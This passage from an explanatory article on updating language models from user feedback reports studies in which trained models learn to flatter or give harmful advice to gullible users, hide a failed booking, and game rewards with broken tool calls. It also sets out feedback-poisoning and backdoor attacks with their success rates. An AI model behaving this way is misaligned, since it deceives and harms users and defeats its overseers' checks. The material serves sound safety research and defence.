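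*LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a paper on deliberate attacks, describes a common assumption that combining many users' preferences dilutes the influence of any one biased user. By that reasoning, the 98% would outvote the 2%. The invented ratings below show when dilution works.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable user | 4 | 9 |
| Other user | 8 | 2 |

With 2% gameable users, a model that is honest with everyone averages 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92, while one that flatters everyone averages 2.14. If the model has to treat everyone alike, honesty scores higher, so the majority protects the gameable users from flattery. But a model that can tell the two groups apart will flatter the gameable users and be honest with the others, which gives 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02. The gain over honesty with everyone is 5 points times the gameable users' share, so it shrinks as they become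 rarer but stays above zero as long as there are any.

The formula for the best policy, given earlier with DPO, multiplies each answer's original probability by exp( r(x, y)/β ) and rescales the results, where x includes the user's profile. Every term concerns one conversation, so the number of other users and their ratings don't affect the result. Suppose β is 1 and the original model flatters both gameable users and other users 1% of the time. The best policy then flatters gameable users 60% of the time and other users about once in 40,000 conversations, whether gameable users make up half of the population or one in a million.

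In practice, training needs enough examples to find the pattern. In a post with the same title as their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. They point out that a language model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. They also report that the rate of harmful answers to gameable users hardly depended on how common those users were.

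### When the model can't be sure who is gameable

The rarity of gameable users offers some protection if the clues are weak. With the ratings above, flattery gains 5 points if the user is gameable and loses 6 if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the probability that the user is gameable is above 6/11, or about 55%. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability that far. The word "gullible" in a profile may well be that strong a clue, but a slightly needy tone isn't.

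Williams and colleagues tested weaker clues too:

- They removed the profiles and made the two groups' opening messages hard to tell apart. The model struggled when it had only one message to go on, but had no trouble after a second.
- They gave both groups identical openings, so that only the user's later behaviour could help. The model gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
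- They made favourite colour the only difference. The model learned to target people who liked red, and learned it faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility, perhaps because its safety training had made it careful with vulnerable people.

Half of the users were gameable in all of these tests, though, so a guess that a user was gameable was much more likely to be right than it would be if only 2% were. The paper's two most worrying results, about rare gameable users and about subtle clues, come from separate experiments. A real log would often have both, and the calculation suggests that this combination is harder to exploit. But a chatbot that remembers a year of someone's conversations has much more evidence about them than two messages provide.

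Paid annotators can make many of the same mistakes as users, but the model normally has no information about the particular annotator who will judge an answer. It can therefore learn tricks that work on annotators in general, such as sounding confident, but it can't learn to use a trick only on annotators who are easily fooled.

### How realistic the simulated users are

In these experiments, a model simulated the users' ratings, following different instructions for gameable users than for others, and the booking tool never worked. The results can't be used as evidence that real people reward harmful advice, because the simulation assumed that some do. The informative result is that, under ordinary training, the trained model learned to identify the gameable users and treat them differently, though no one intended it to.

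Williams and colleagues answer that their simulated feedback need only be realistic for a small minority of users, since the model learned to target even 2% of them. They decided against using real users because repeated deployment would be costly and could raise ethical problems. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real annotators that wrong answers were right. They argue that users should be easier to exploit than those annotators because a chatbot knows more about its users.

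Their reply supports the claim that this could happen, but gives little evidence of how often it would. Every therapy-talk user was struggling with some temptation, so the 2% is a share of an unusual group, and gameable conversations would be a much smaller share of a general log. That smaller share could still involve many people, since OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, and 0.01% of them would be 50,000. But the simulation also rated every conversation consistently, while real users rate few answers and sometimes click the wrong button, which would make a rare pattern harder to learn.

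There is some similar evidence from real products. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. They suggest this training could have contributed, but they can't show that it did because they have no access to the models. If OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o case is right, real ratings can make a large commercial model more flattering, though OpenAI didn't report that the model singled out vulnerable users.

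### What standard tests miss

A company could run standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity before release to try to catch all this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the same paper, report their trained models' scores on three such tests, where higher scores are worse. One measures how far a user's suggestion changes the model's answers to quiz questions. Another measures whether the model's comments on a piece of work depend on what the user thinks of it. In the third, the model completes each of a set of sentences 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion.

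| Model | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, comments on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

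The model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as the original. The one that targeted 2% of users looks slightly better, because the test questions don't come from anyone it has learned to recognise as gameable. The action-advice model also improved on all three tests while learning to talk people into taking risks.

Tests on conversations like those in the training data have a better chance of catching the harm. Advice that harms 75% of a 2% minority of users would show up in 1.5% of all conversations, far above the rates OpenAI estimates with its deployment simulation. But the simulation would have to give the model whatever memory or earlier messages identify those users, and the software that labels the answers would have to detect the harm.

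Reviewers could also read the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy-talk model to write out its reasons before answering. It rarely stated a harmful motive and nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when the conversation included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. Training had never included written reasoning, so the distorted justifications seem to be a side effect. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A reviewer who searched only for openly malicious plans would miss most of these cases.

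### Safety data and LLM judges

In one attempt to prevent the behaviour, the researchers mixed examples from two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but wasn't very effective, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the test scores, as the row for added safety data shows, so a developer relying on those scores would conclude that the remedy had worked.

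The examples probably failed because they taught the model how to behave in conversations without gullible users. A model that can tell a gullible user from an independent one can also tell a typical safety question from a conversation with a gullible user.

Their other attempt used an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each update. In some versions, the judge followed a general instruction or a list of principles. In another, it scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed everything above 2. A further version kept the harmful answers as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and combining the scores with the negative examples didn't give the added benefits of both.

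The filter didn't stop the deception in booking-assistance. The model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them. When one user was considering a film festival but was worried about the subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. It didn't mention that the booking system had failed. She would eventually have discovered a lie about the booking, but she might never question this advice. The judge was given the error, along with instructions explaining that the user couldn't see it and that hiding it was deception, but it still let many of these answers through.

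In therapy-talk, the judge did recognise most of the harm, but the model learned to cause it anyway. Suppose we score how strongly each answer encourages a user to drink, from 0 to 10, and the judge removes everything above 4. Among the remaining answers, gameable users prefer the 4s to the 0s, so training favours more encouragement. The model's next answers are more encouraging on average, and some reach 6 or 7. The judge removes those, but users still prefer the 4s to the 1s, so training keeps pushing the model in the same direction. In their post, Williams and colleagues report that the judge eventually rejected almost all of the therapy-talk conversations. By then the model had learned to give extremely harmful advice without being trained on any example the judge considered harmful.

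This suggests using the same judge after release as well, to block answers before users see them. It could block most of the harmful answers in therapy-talk and political-questions, but would help much less in the other two settings, where it often failed to detect the problem. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is an old, small model, and a better one might detect that a chatbot has changed the subject after an error.

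### Later ratings and other rewards

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses a different cause, which is that users rate answers too early. Someone who praised an assistant for booking a restaurant table would not repeat the praise after arriving to find no table. But OpenAI has announced only an intention, with no results, and late ratings have their own problems. Users rarely rate answers even when the button is in front of them, and fewer still would respond a month later. Those who did might not remember which of forty answers had been bad advice. Some harm, such as the effects of smoking, takes decades to appear.

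Late ratings still measure approval. A person who enjoys having his politics confirmed may be just as pleased a year later, and someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may report high satisfaction with it. Some researchers expect training over longer periods to make manipulation worse, because a model would have time to change what a user wants. Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps and didn't see significantly more harm than with one or two, but the training was too unstable for them to conclude much.

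Another option is to keep users' ratings and combine them with a reward that doesn't depend on pleasing the user. OpenAI believed its primary reward signal had served this purpose before the April update. In the invented example above, flattery gets the lower combined reward as long as the ratings have less than a quarter of the weight. But a developer can't calculate that limit in advance, because it depends on how much users like flattery and how much the other reward penalises it, and both vary with the subject.

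The other reward must also distinguish good answers from bad ones. If a judge doesn't detect the problem with talking a user out of a film festival after a booking fails, it will score that answer about as highly as an honest report of the error, and the user's rating will decide between them. The error message in the log is better evidence than either opinion, and developers can use it in training to penalise any answer that hides the failure, but there is no such record for advice about a marriage or a relapse.

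## What happens when a model is updated repeatedly from its own conversations

A user may thank a chatbot that hides a failed booking, and her thanks go into the log that trains the next version. If that version hides failures more often, more users thank it after a hidden failure, and the next log contains more of these conversations. Many of the experiments described so far train on another model's old log. Such training can't produce this loop, because the log stays the same however the trained model behaves.

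Repeatedly training a model on its own conversations can reduce its failures even if the selection method makes many mistakes, as long as it keeps a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Suppose a model fails at a share f of its tasks. The developer keeps a share a of the failures and a share b of the successes as training examples, and the next model fails as often as the examples it imitates. Each round then multiplies the odds of failure, f/(1 − f), by a/b. If the developer keeps 40% of the failures and 80% of the successes, a failure rate of 50% drops to 33%, 20% and 11% over three rounds. With the two shares swapped, it rises to 67%, 80% and 89%. Real training is more complicated, since models don't copy their examples exactly, and a and b change as the model does.

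The loop can also weaken skills that users rarely need. Suppose a chatbot trains every night on its 50 latest accepted conversations, and 1% of accepted conversations are about tax. On about 60% of nights, the training data contains no tax conversations, but the updates still change the parameters the model uses for tax. If the model gets worse at tax, users accept fewer of its tax answers, and tax examples become even rarer in the training data.

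### A game in which the loop worked

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) repeatedly updated IDEFICS2-8B, an open model that handles images and text, from its conversations with real people. The model and a human partner play a game in which both see the same ten abstract shapes, in different orders. The human knows which three to five are the targets and describes them in writing ("select the butterfly"), and the model selects or deselects shapes. They win if the model has selected exactly the targets before they run out of turns.

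Chen and colleagues first trained the model on 90 turns from games between two humans. It then played about 330 games per round with paid players. After each round, the original IDEFICS2-8B used the players' messages to label each of the game-playing model's moves as good or bad. In the most successful version, Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the good moves only.

Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of humans. In the last round, the researchers also brought back the first model to check whether the players had become better at describing shapes. It won 33% of its games, which rules out most of that explanation. The share of single moves that exactly matched a human annotator's choice rose less, from 31% to 53%, although three annotators all chose the same move only 65% of the time.

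This game suits the method unusually well. Players see every selection on the screen, with wrong ones marked in red, so a player who writes "good" knows that the move was good. Players also earned a bonus for winning, which gave them a reason to correct mistakes. When annotators judged from the next message whether a player was satisfied, they agreed 93% of the time. In contrast, a tenant who thanks a chatbot for an email may not know that the notice period in it is wrong.

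Chen and colleagues also trained this version cautiously. In every round, they went back to the original model and retrained it on all the games so far, together with the human games. The versions that used KTO instead continued from the previous round's model, and one of them began to produce nonsense such as "Deselect select". KTO also trained on the bad moves, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the trouble. Even the best version stalled in rounds 4 and 5 before improving again. It probably lost some abilities outside the game, as the researchers acknowledge, but they did not measure this.

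### Nightly updates under different judges

Kongsilp, whose study included the customers who thanked an agent for failures, followed much smaller models for much longer. The study covers 127 simulated "lives" of six days to a year, each of which is one copy of an agent that works by day and trains at night. The agents were Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and the training changed only a small LoRA adapter.

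Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated shop with 1,000 products. Each day the agent received 30 shopping requests, such as men's loafers in a certain size and below a certain price, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night the agent trained on the attempts a judge had accepted that day, along with accepted attempts from recent nights. It regularly took a test of 50 requests it never trained on, scored out of 100.

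The study compares five judges. The table gives each one's average exam score on day 14.

| What decides which attempts become lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome, from the benchmark | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The agent itself | 27.0 |
| The agent itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| A separate model that reads the user's reaction (three versions, in later experiments) | 39.7, 22.5, 45.1 |
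| Nothing (no training) | 14.2 |

Agents that judged themselves learned quickly at first. By day 7, they averaged 55 if they judged without the user's words and 45 if they judged with them, but a week later every agent had fallen below its day-7 score. Kongsilp then started five new agents that judged themselves after hearing the user, and ran them for a year. They peaked at about 52 around day 6, had fallen back to 15 by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end, with three of the five at zero. A single agent that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onwards. None of the four adapter designs tested prevented the decline, including two that froze earlier learning.

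In the self-judged lives, between 17% and 47% of the lessons were failed attempts, which may explain the decline. But the self-judged lives with more failures did not clearly end up worse. Unlike the true-outcome lives, the self-judged lives also got a second try at rejected tasks and trained with DPO on the results.

The agent mostly learned a very simple skill, pressing "Buy Now". Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The agents that collapsed had mostly stopped pressing the button.

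### Polite failures and scarce lessons

The separate judge is another Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it stays frozen throughout a life. It receives the user's request, what the user did next and what the user wrote, but never what the agent did. It outputs 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part wrong), 0 (wrong) or "null" (unclear). Each output begins with a different token, so the probability of the first token serves as a measure of confidence. If that probability is below a threshold, the judge abstains and the agent learns nothing from the attempt.

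Its first version did fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly to the outcome. Kongsilp then made the simulated users' manners more realistic, including how they politely gave up, and tested a second version. One user asked for loafers, got nothing, and left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge scored this 100 with a confidence of 0.92. Three of the five agents learned from one to three such reactions on the first night, fell to 0 to 3 points the next day, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

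For the third version, Kongsilp split the decision into two questions. The judge must first be at least 80% confident that the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for trying, settling for something and moving on without comment don't count. If the reaction passes, the judge chooses a score, and it must be at least 70% confident in that too. On recorded reactions, this reduced the share of give-ups and polite complaints mistaken for success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also reduced the share of plain acceptances recognised from 70% to 59%. The test was not fully independent, because the guide for labelling the judge's training data included an example almost identical to the reactions that had fooled the earlier version.

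With this judge, four of five agents scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by agents that learned from true outcomes. The fifth learned from a single conversation that ended in a polite give-up on its first night, and it scored zero for all 60 days. The other four later fell to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, although at most 10% of the conversations they learned from were failures.

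They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the true-outcome agents. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the fading open, partly because agents in an earlier experiment had learned from even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks. Repetition might have contributed. The agents trained each night on roughly their last 40 to 50 lessons, so at two a day they reused each lesson for about three weeks, while at 20 a day they reused it for only two or three days. Testing an agent with true outcomes but only two lessons a day would show whether scarcity alone causes the fading.

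Across 97 of the two-week lives, the share of failures among an agent's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. (At −1, ranking the agents by share of failures would exactly reverse their ranking by score.) The relationship is strong but partly circular, because a collapsed agent can produce only failures. It also weakens to −0.61 without the true-outcome agents. The first night is better evidence, because all the agents started at about the same level. Of the 20 agents with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

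### When the customer can't see the result

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tested the third judge on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. There, 80% of the lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. The judge was right that these customers were pleased, but they were pleased because they didn't know that the agent had used the wrong payment card or missed a detail.

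Before any training, the judge accepted 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones. One reason may be that some airline tasks call for a refusal, and customers seldom thank an agent for refusing. By the formula above, these rates multiply the odds of failure by five, so a success rate of 25% would fall to about 6% after one round. The larger agents' success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2% in 30 days. The formula wrongly predicts improvement on shop orders, where the judge accepted half of the successes and only 6% of the failures but the agents' success rate fell from 11% to 3%. Each night's training mixed both kinds of conversation, so training on failed airline conversations may have made the agents worse at shop orders too.

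Even when the larger agents learned only from true successes, their overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where they succeeded most often. Their airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while their score on phone-support tasks, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The exams were small, with only three agents for each judge and model size, and Kongsilp treats changes under 10 points as noise.

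The study is a preprint by one author, whose company funded it, and all its users were simulated. Kongsilp wrote the behaviour of the WebShop users and so chose how often they politely gave up. Larger models may also judge their own work better and be less damaged by a single bad training example. If a company trained on thousands of conversations a night, one thank-you would not make up most of its data, but a larger log won't help if customers systematically thank the chatbot for failures they can't see.

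### Products that learn from use

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published the clearest accounts of frequent updates in a commercial product. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept a suggestion by pressing a key. Cursor releases a new version and collects the reactions needed for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' judgments and release new models only every few months.

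In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was mostly that they were interrupted less.

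In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the system can produce an improved version of the model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and answers came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest but useful, though they are the company's own figures and were reported without the number of users or the margin of error.

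Training exploited faults in the reward twice:

- Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, which spared it the penalty. Cursor now counts broken calls as bad examples.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits that the model made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling number of edits and changed the reward.

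Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating in live training than in a simulation, because real users have work to finish. This is plausible for code, which the programmer will run sooner or later. But they add that the reward must capture what users want, and in both of these faults it did not. A question is also a less obvious failure than a broken program, and Cursor noticed the shift towards asking questions through its own monitoring.

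*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower loop that Meta used for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It covers 15 versions of the model, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. Seven of those eight raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them, though greater engagement doesn't establish that people were better off. Paid annotators supplied the main reward, and users' behaviour played a smaller part because Nie and colleagues found it too noisy.

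The twelfth version failed. A reward signal based on users' conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%, but a signal based on internal testers' conversations scored them higher in only 43.7%. Real users used this version 2.9% less by Meta's measure, and its answers were full of emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to give answers that the reward model could not score reliably.

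A single round of training can have similar effects if it optimizes strongly enough for user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to attract "love" reactions. In a live test, versions trained with more weight on these reactions received more of them and wrote in a more "bubbly" tone. The version with the most weight on them also began ending conversations for no reason.

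### Brakes on drift

Mixing old data into each update should help a model retain its skills. Chen and colleagues included their human games in every round, and Meta added some of the data that had trained its original Llama model. Neither team tested the effect by leaving the old data out. Meta's last model before the launch still scored 50.5% on a set of difficult maths problems, down from the original's 68.0%, and 66.6% on a programming test, down from 86.0%. Reusing old data also preserves any mistakes in it. Kongsilp's collapsed agents kept training on the failures that had caused their collapse, so it matters whether the developer has checked the old examples.

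Freezing the judge prevents the model from changing the standard it has to meet. The original IDEFICS2-8B classified players' reactions with stable accuracy over all six rounds, even though the game-playing model changed a great deal. But judging answers is harder than recognising praise, and a frozen judge of answers can go out of date. Meta's reward model from September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its own month but only 57.2% of those from the next, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining with the new month's data raised agreement to 72.1%. A developer may therefore need to keep updating the judge, using fresh human judgments rather than the model's own. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% from its reward models, and treats anything above 65%, or a large gap between its two signals, as a warning. The next three versions kept to this limit and raised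 engagement, which is encouraging, though the limit is based on a single clear failure.

Verified outcomes are the safeguard with the best evidence. Using them kept an agent's shopping score steady for a year, although only one agent ran that long, and would have excluded all the polite failures. On τ²-bench, the agents' skills still narrowed, so a developer would also need to balance the lessons across different kinds of task. Kongsilp recommends this balancing but did not test it. Many conversations also have no outcome to verify.

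Fixed tests on tasks outside the training data can show a decline that isn't visible in users' reactions. Cursor runs such tests before releasing each version of Composer, and Meta keeps its test conversations separate from its training data. Kongsilp's agents took an exam every morning of their first month, but the results weren't used to control their training. If they had been, the three agents whose scores fell to between 0 and 3 points after one night could have been restored to the previous day's adapter, losing only one day's learning. A gradual decline is harder to stop this way because each night's loss may be smaller than the noise in the exam. Comparing each version with the best earlier one, not just the previous day's, would catch the decline sooner.

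*SAGE* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Each cycle changes the chatbot's system prompt, not its parameters. Slingshot AI tests one to three new prompts, which clinicians have reviewed, on real users alongside the current one. It rejects any prompt that does worse on separate tests of safety or sycophancy, then adopts the one that most improves the share of users who return the next day. If none qualifies, the current prompt stays. A prompt that makes the chatbot more flattering is therefore rejected even if it brings more people back, as long as the tests detect the flattery.

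A developer can quickly restore an earlier version of a model once someone notices a problem, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within about a day. But the bad version's conversations stay in the log. The restored model will train on them in the next update unless the developer labels each conversation with the version that produced it and excludes the bad version's.

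## Malicious feedback

In feedback poisoning, an attacker praises a chatbot's answer, knowing it is wrong, so that a later version of the model will give it to other people. Ordinary users who thank a chatbot for a wrong answer usually believe it. A company might poison feedback to get a chatbot to recommend its products, and a criminal might do so to get a coding assistant to write programs that are easy to break into.

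### What the attacker controls

An attacker who is an ordinary user can choose what to ask and how to rate the answer, but the model writes the answer and the developer decides how to train on it. Some other attackers have more control.

| Attacker | Request | Answer | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who supplies training examples | The attacker writes it | The attacker writes it | None needed |
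| User of a code assistant that trains on corrections | The attacker writes it | The model writes it and the attacker edits it | The edit |
| Paid annotator | The attacker writes it | The model writes two | The attacker ranks them |
| Ordinary chatbot user | The attacker writes it | The model writes it | The attacker rates it |

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a paid annotator who tries to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a trigger, such as a secret word. Rando and Tramèr simulated dishonest rankings in an existing set of human preferences, so that a harmful answer ranked higher whenever the secret word was present. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 examples, was enough to corrupt a reward model. The model scored the safer answer higher only 43% of the time when the request contained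 the secret word, down from 73%, but it was as accurate as before on requests without the word.

The chatbot was harder to corrupt. Training it with the poisoned reward model reliably produced the backdoor only when about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 examples, was poisoned. Rando and Tramèr think poisoning that much data is probably impractical. Annotators have no more control over the text of an answer than users do, but a developer chooses its annotators and can dismiss them, while almost anyone can open a chatbot account.

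Users who write follow-ups may influence training more than users who only click a button. If a developer uses complaints to rewrite answers, an attacker's false correction could become part of the preferred answer. The experiments below use ratings or edited code, so they don't measure this risk.

### Rewarding a false statement

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested an attack that an ordinary user could carry out in *LLM Hypnosis*. The attacker gets the model to make a false statement only some of the time and rewards it when it does. If the model made the statement every time, training would have little to reinforce.

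Their main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback. To find out how much this kind of training could achieve, they first gave the attacker extra access and inserted false statements directly as praised answers to plain questions. The trained model picked the false statement in 97% of two-option questions and made it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

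The attack was weaker when the attacker had only a user's access:

| What the attacker wanted | Model picks the poisoned option out of two | Model produces it in an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a fictional animal | 5% before, 51% or 65% after, depending on the prompts | No clear effect |
| Belief in false financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% after |

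The model had gone from firmly rejecting the false statement to having almost no preference, since guessing between two options gives 50%. The 51% therefore doesn't show that it had come to believe in the animal. The result for financial news is stronger, but the model still went back to its usual answers when it had to write an answer itself. It did so even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, the model produced the false claims in 16% of its answers.

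The insecure code is the most worrying result, since people ask coding assistants to write code, not to choose between two versions. The insecure version also works, so a programmer may not notice anything wrong. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than accept a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

The paper repeats the fictional-animal experiment with DPO and describes the effects as comparable to those of KTO. But its figures are 11% for two-option questions, which could be a rate or an increase, and 5% for open-ended answers. Either way, the effect is much smaller than with KTO.

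*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between preferring an answer and writing it. The attacker in this study can write training examples, and 10% of the DPO pairs favoured answers that were negative about AI. The two trained models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new requests. Multiple-choice results therefore probably overstate the effect other users would see.

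### Whether the number or the share matters

A commercial log is far larger than 2,000 examples. If the attacker must supply 10% of the data, that means 200 examples out of 2,000 but 100,000 out of a million, which would be hard to do unnoticed. If the attacker needs a fixed number of examples, 200 might be enough for either dataset.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

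They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

These attackers could write whole training examples, and none of the experiments used ratings. The backdoors depended on triggers that ordinary data rarely contains, so adding more ordinary data provided few counterexamples. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot.

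For ratings, there is less evidence on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more, and it is mixed. In *LLM Hypnosis*, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to pick the false financial news 73% of the time. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share mattered more, because two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%, although the model saw more poisoned examples in total. But the second pass repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that a fixed number is enough.

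The ordinary examples in *LLM Hypnosis* came from a general dataset and were mostly unrelated to the attacker's claims. In a real log, honest users may also rate answers to the question the attacker targets. Suppose an attacker gives 200 ratings in one month in favour of a false answer. If honest users rate answers to that question 50 times that month, the attacker supplies 80% of the ratings on it. If they rate them 20,000 times, the attacker supplies about 1%, even if the whole log is the same size. This suggests that obscure subjects, such as a small company or a rarely used software library, are at much greater risk than popular ones such as the stock market, but confirming this would require an experiment that includes honest ratings on the same subject.

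A developer may also train on only a fraction of its log. If it samples one rated conversation in fifty, about four of the attacker's 200 ratings enter the training data. To get 200 in, the attacker would need to submit about 10,000. Companies don't publish these fractions or how much weight they give ratings compared with other rewards, so outsiders can't work out how many ratings an attack on ChatGPT or Claude would take.

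Better models don't necessarily prevent the first part of the attack, which is getting the model to produce a false statement. When Hillel and colleagues tried this on GPT-5, it produced the false statement 43% of the time. They couldn't train GPT-5 on the result, so they showed only that an attacker could obtain false answers and then praise them, not that the praise would change the model.

### Code assistants

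*FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) examines code assistants that learn from users' corrections. If a programmer changes a suggestion, the system may store the corrected version and learn from it, so an attacker could write part of the training data.

They built a local system around a model with 350 million parameters and trained it on five batches of code in turn, one of which contained poisoned corrections. Nine poisoned examples out of about 85,000 were enough to plant a backdoor. When the trigger was present, the model produced the attacker's code 69% of the time for an outdated form of encryption, 29% for a malicious software library and 21% for an advertisement. With ten times as many poisoned examples, all three rates were about 94%.

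Later training on clean code could remove the backdoors. All three had disappeared after four clean batches when the first batch contained the smallest amount of poisoned data, but two still worked more than 90% of the time when 1% of the first batch was poisoned. An attacker could also restore a lost backdoor by submitting poisoned corrections again, so frequent updates don't reliably solve the problem.

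Some systems store users' corrections and show them to the model as examples when another user makes a similar request, instead of training on them. In a copy of one such system, an attacker's instructions affected between 0.6% and 8.8% of other users' requests. Deleting a stored example is much easier than removing something a model has learned.

### Separating helpful users from trolls

An early defence came from the BlenderBot project. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a program to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from users. Each simulated user labelled about ten messages, and half were trolls.

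To find the trolls, they divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They repeated this for each part. They removed all the labels of any user who disagreed with the model too often. For the remaining users, they removed only the labels that the model disagreed with. The table shows the trained program's error rate, where guessing would give 50%.

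| Method | No trolls | Trolls who usually give the wrong label | Trolls who submit only disguised unsafe messages and call them safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove the trolls' bad data using the true labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

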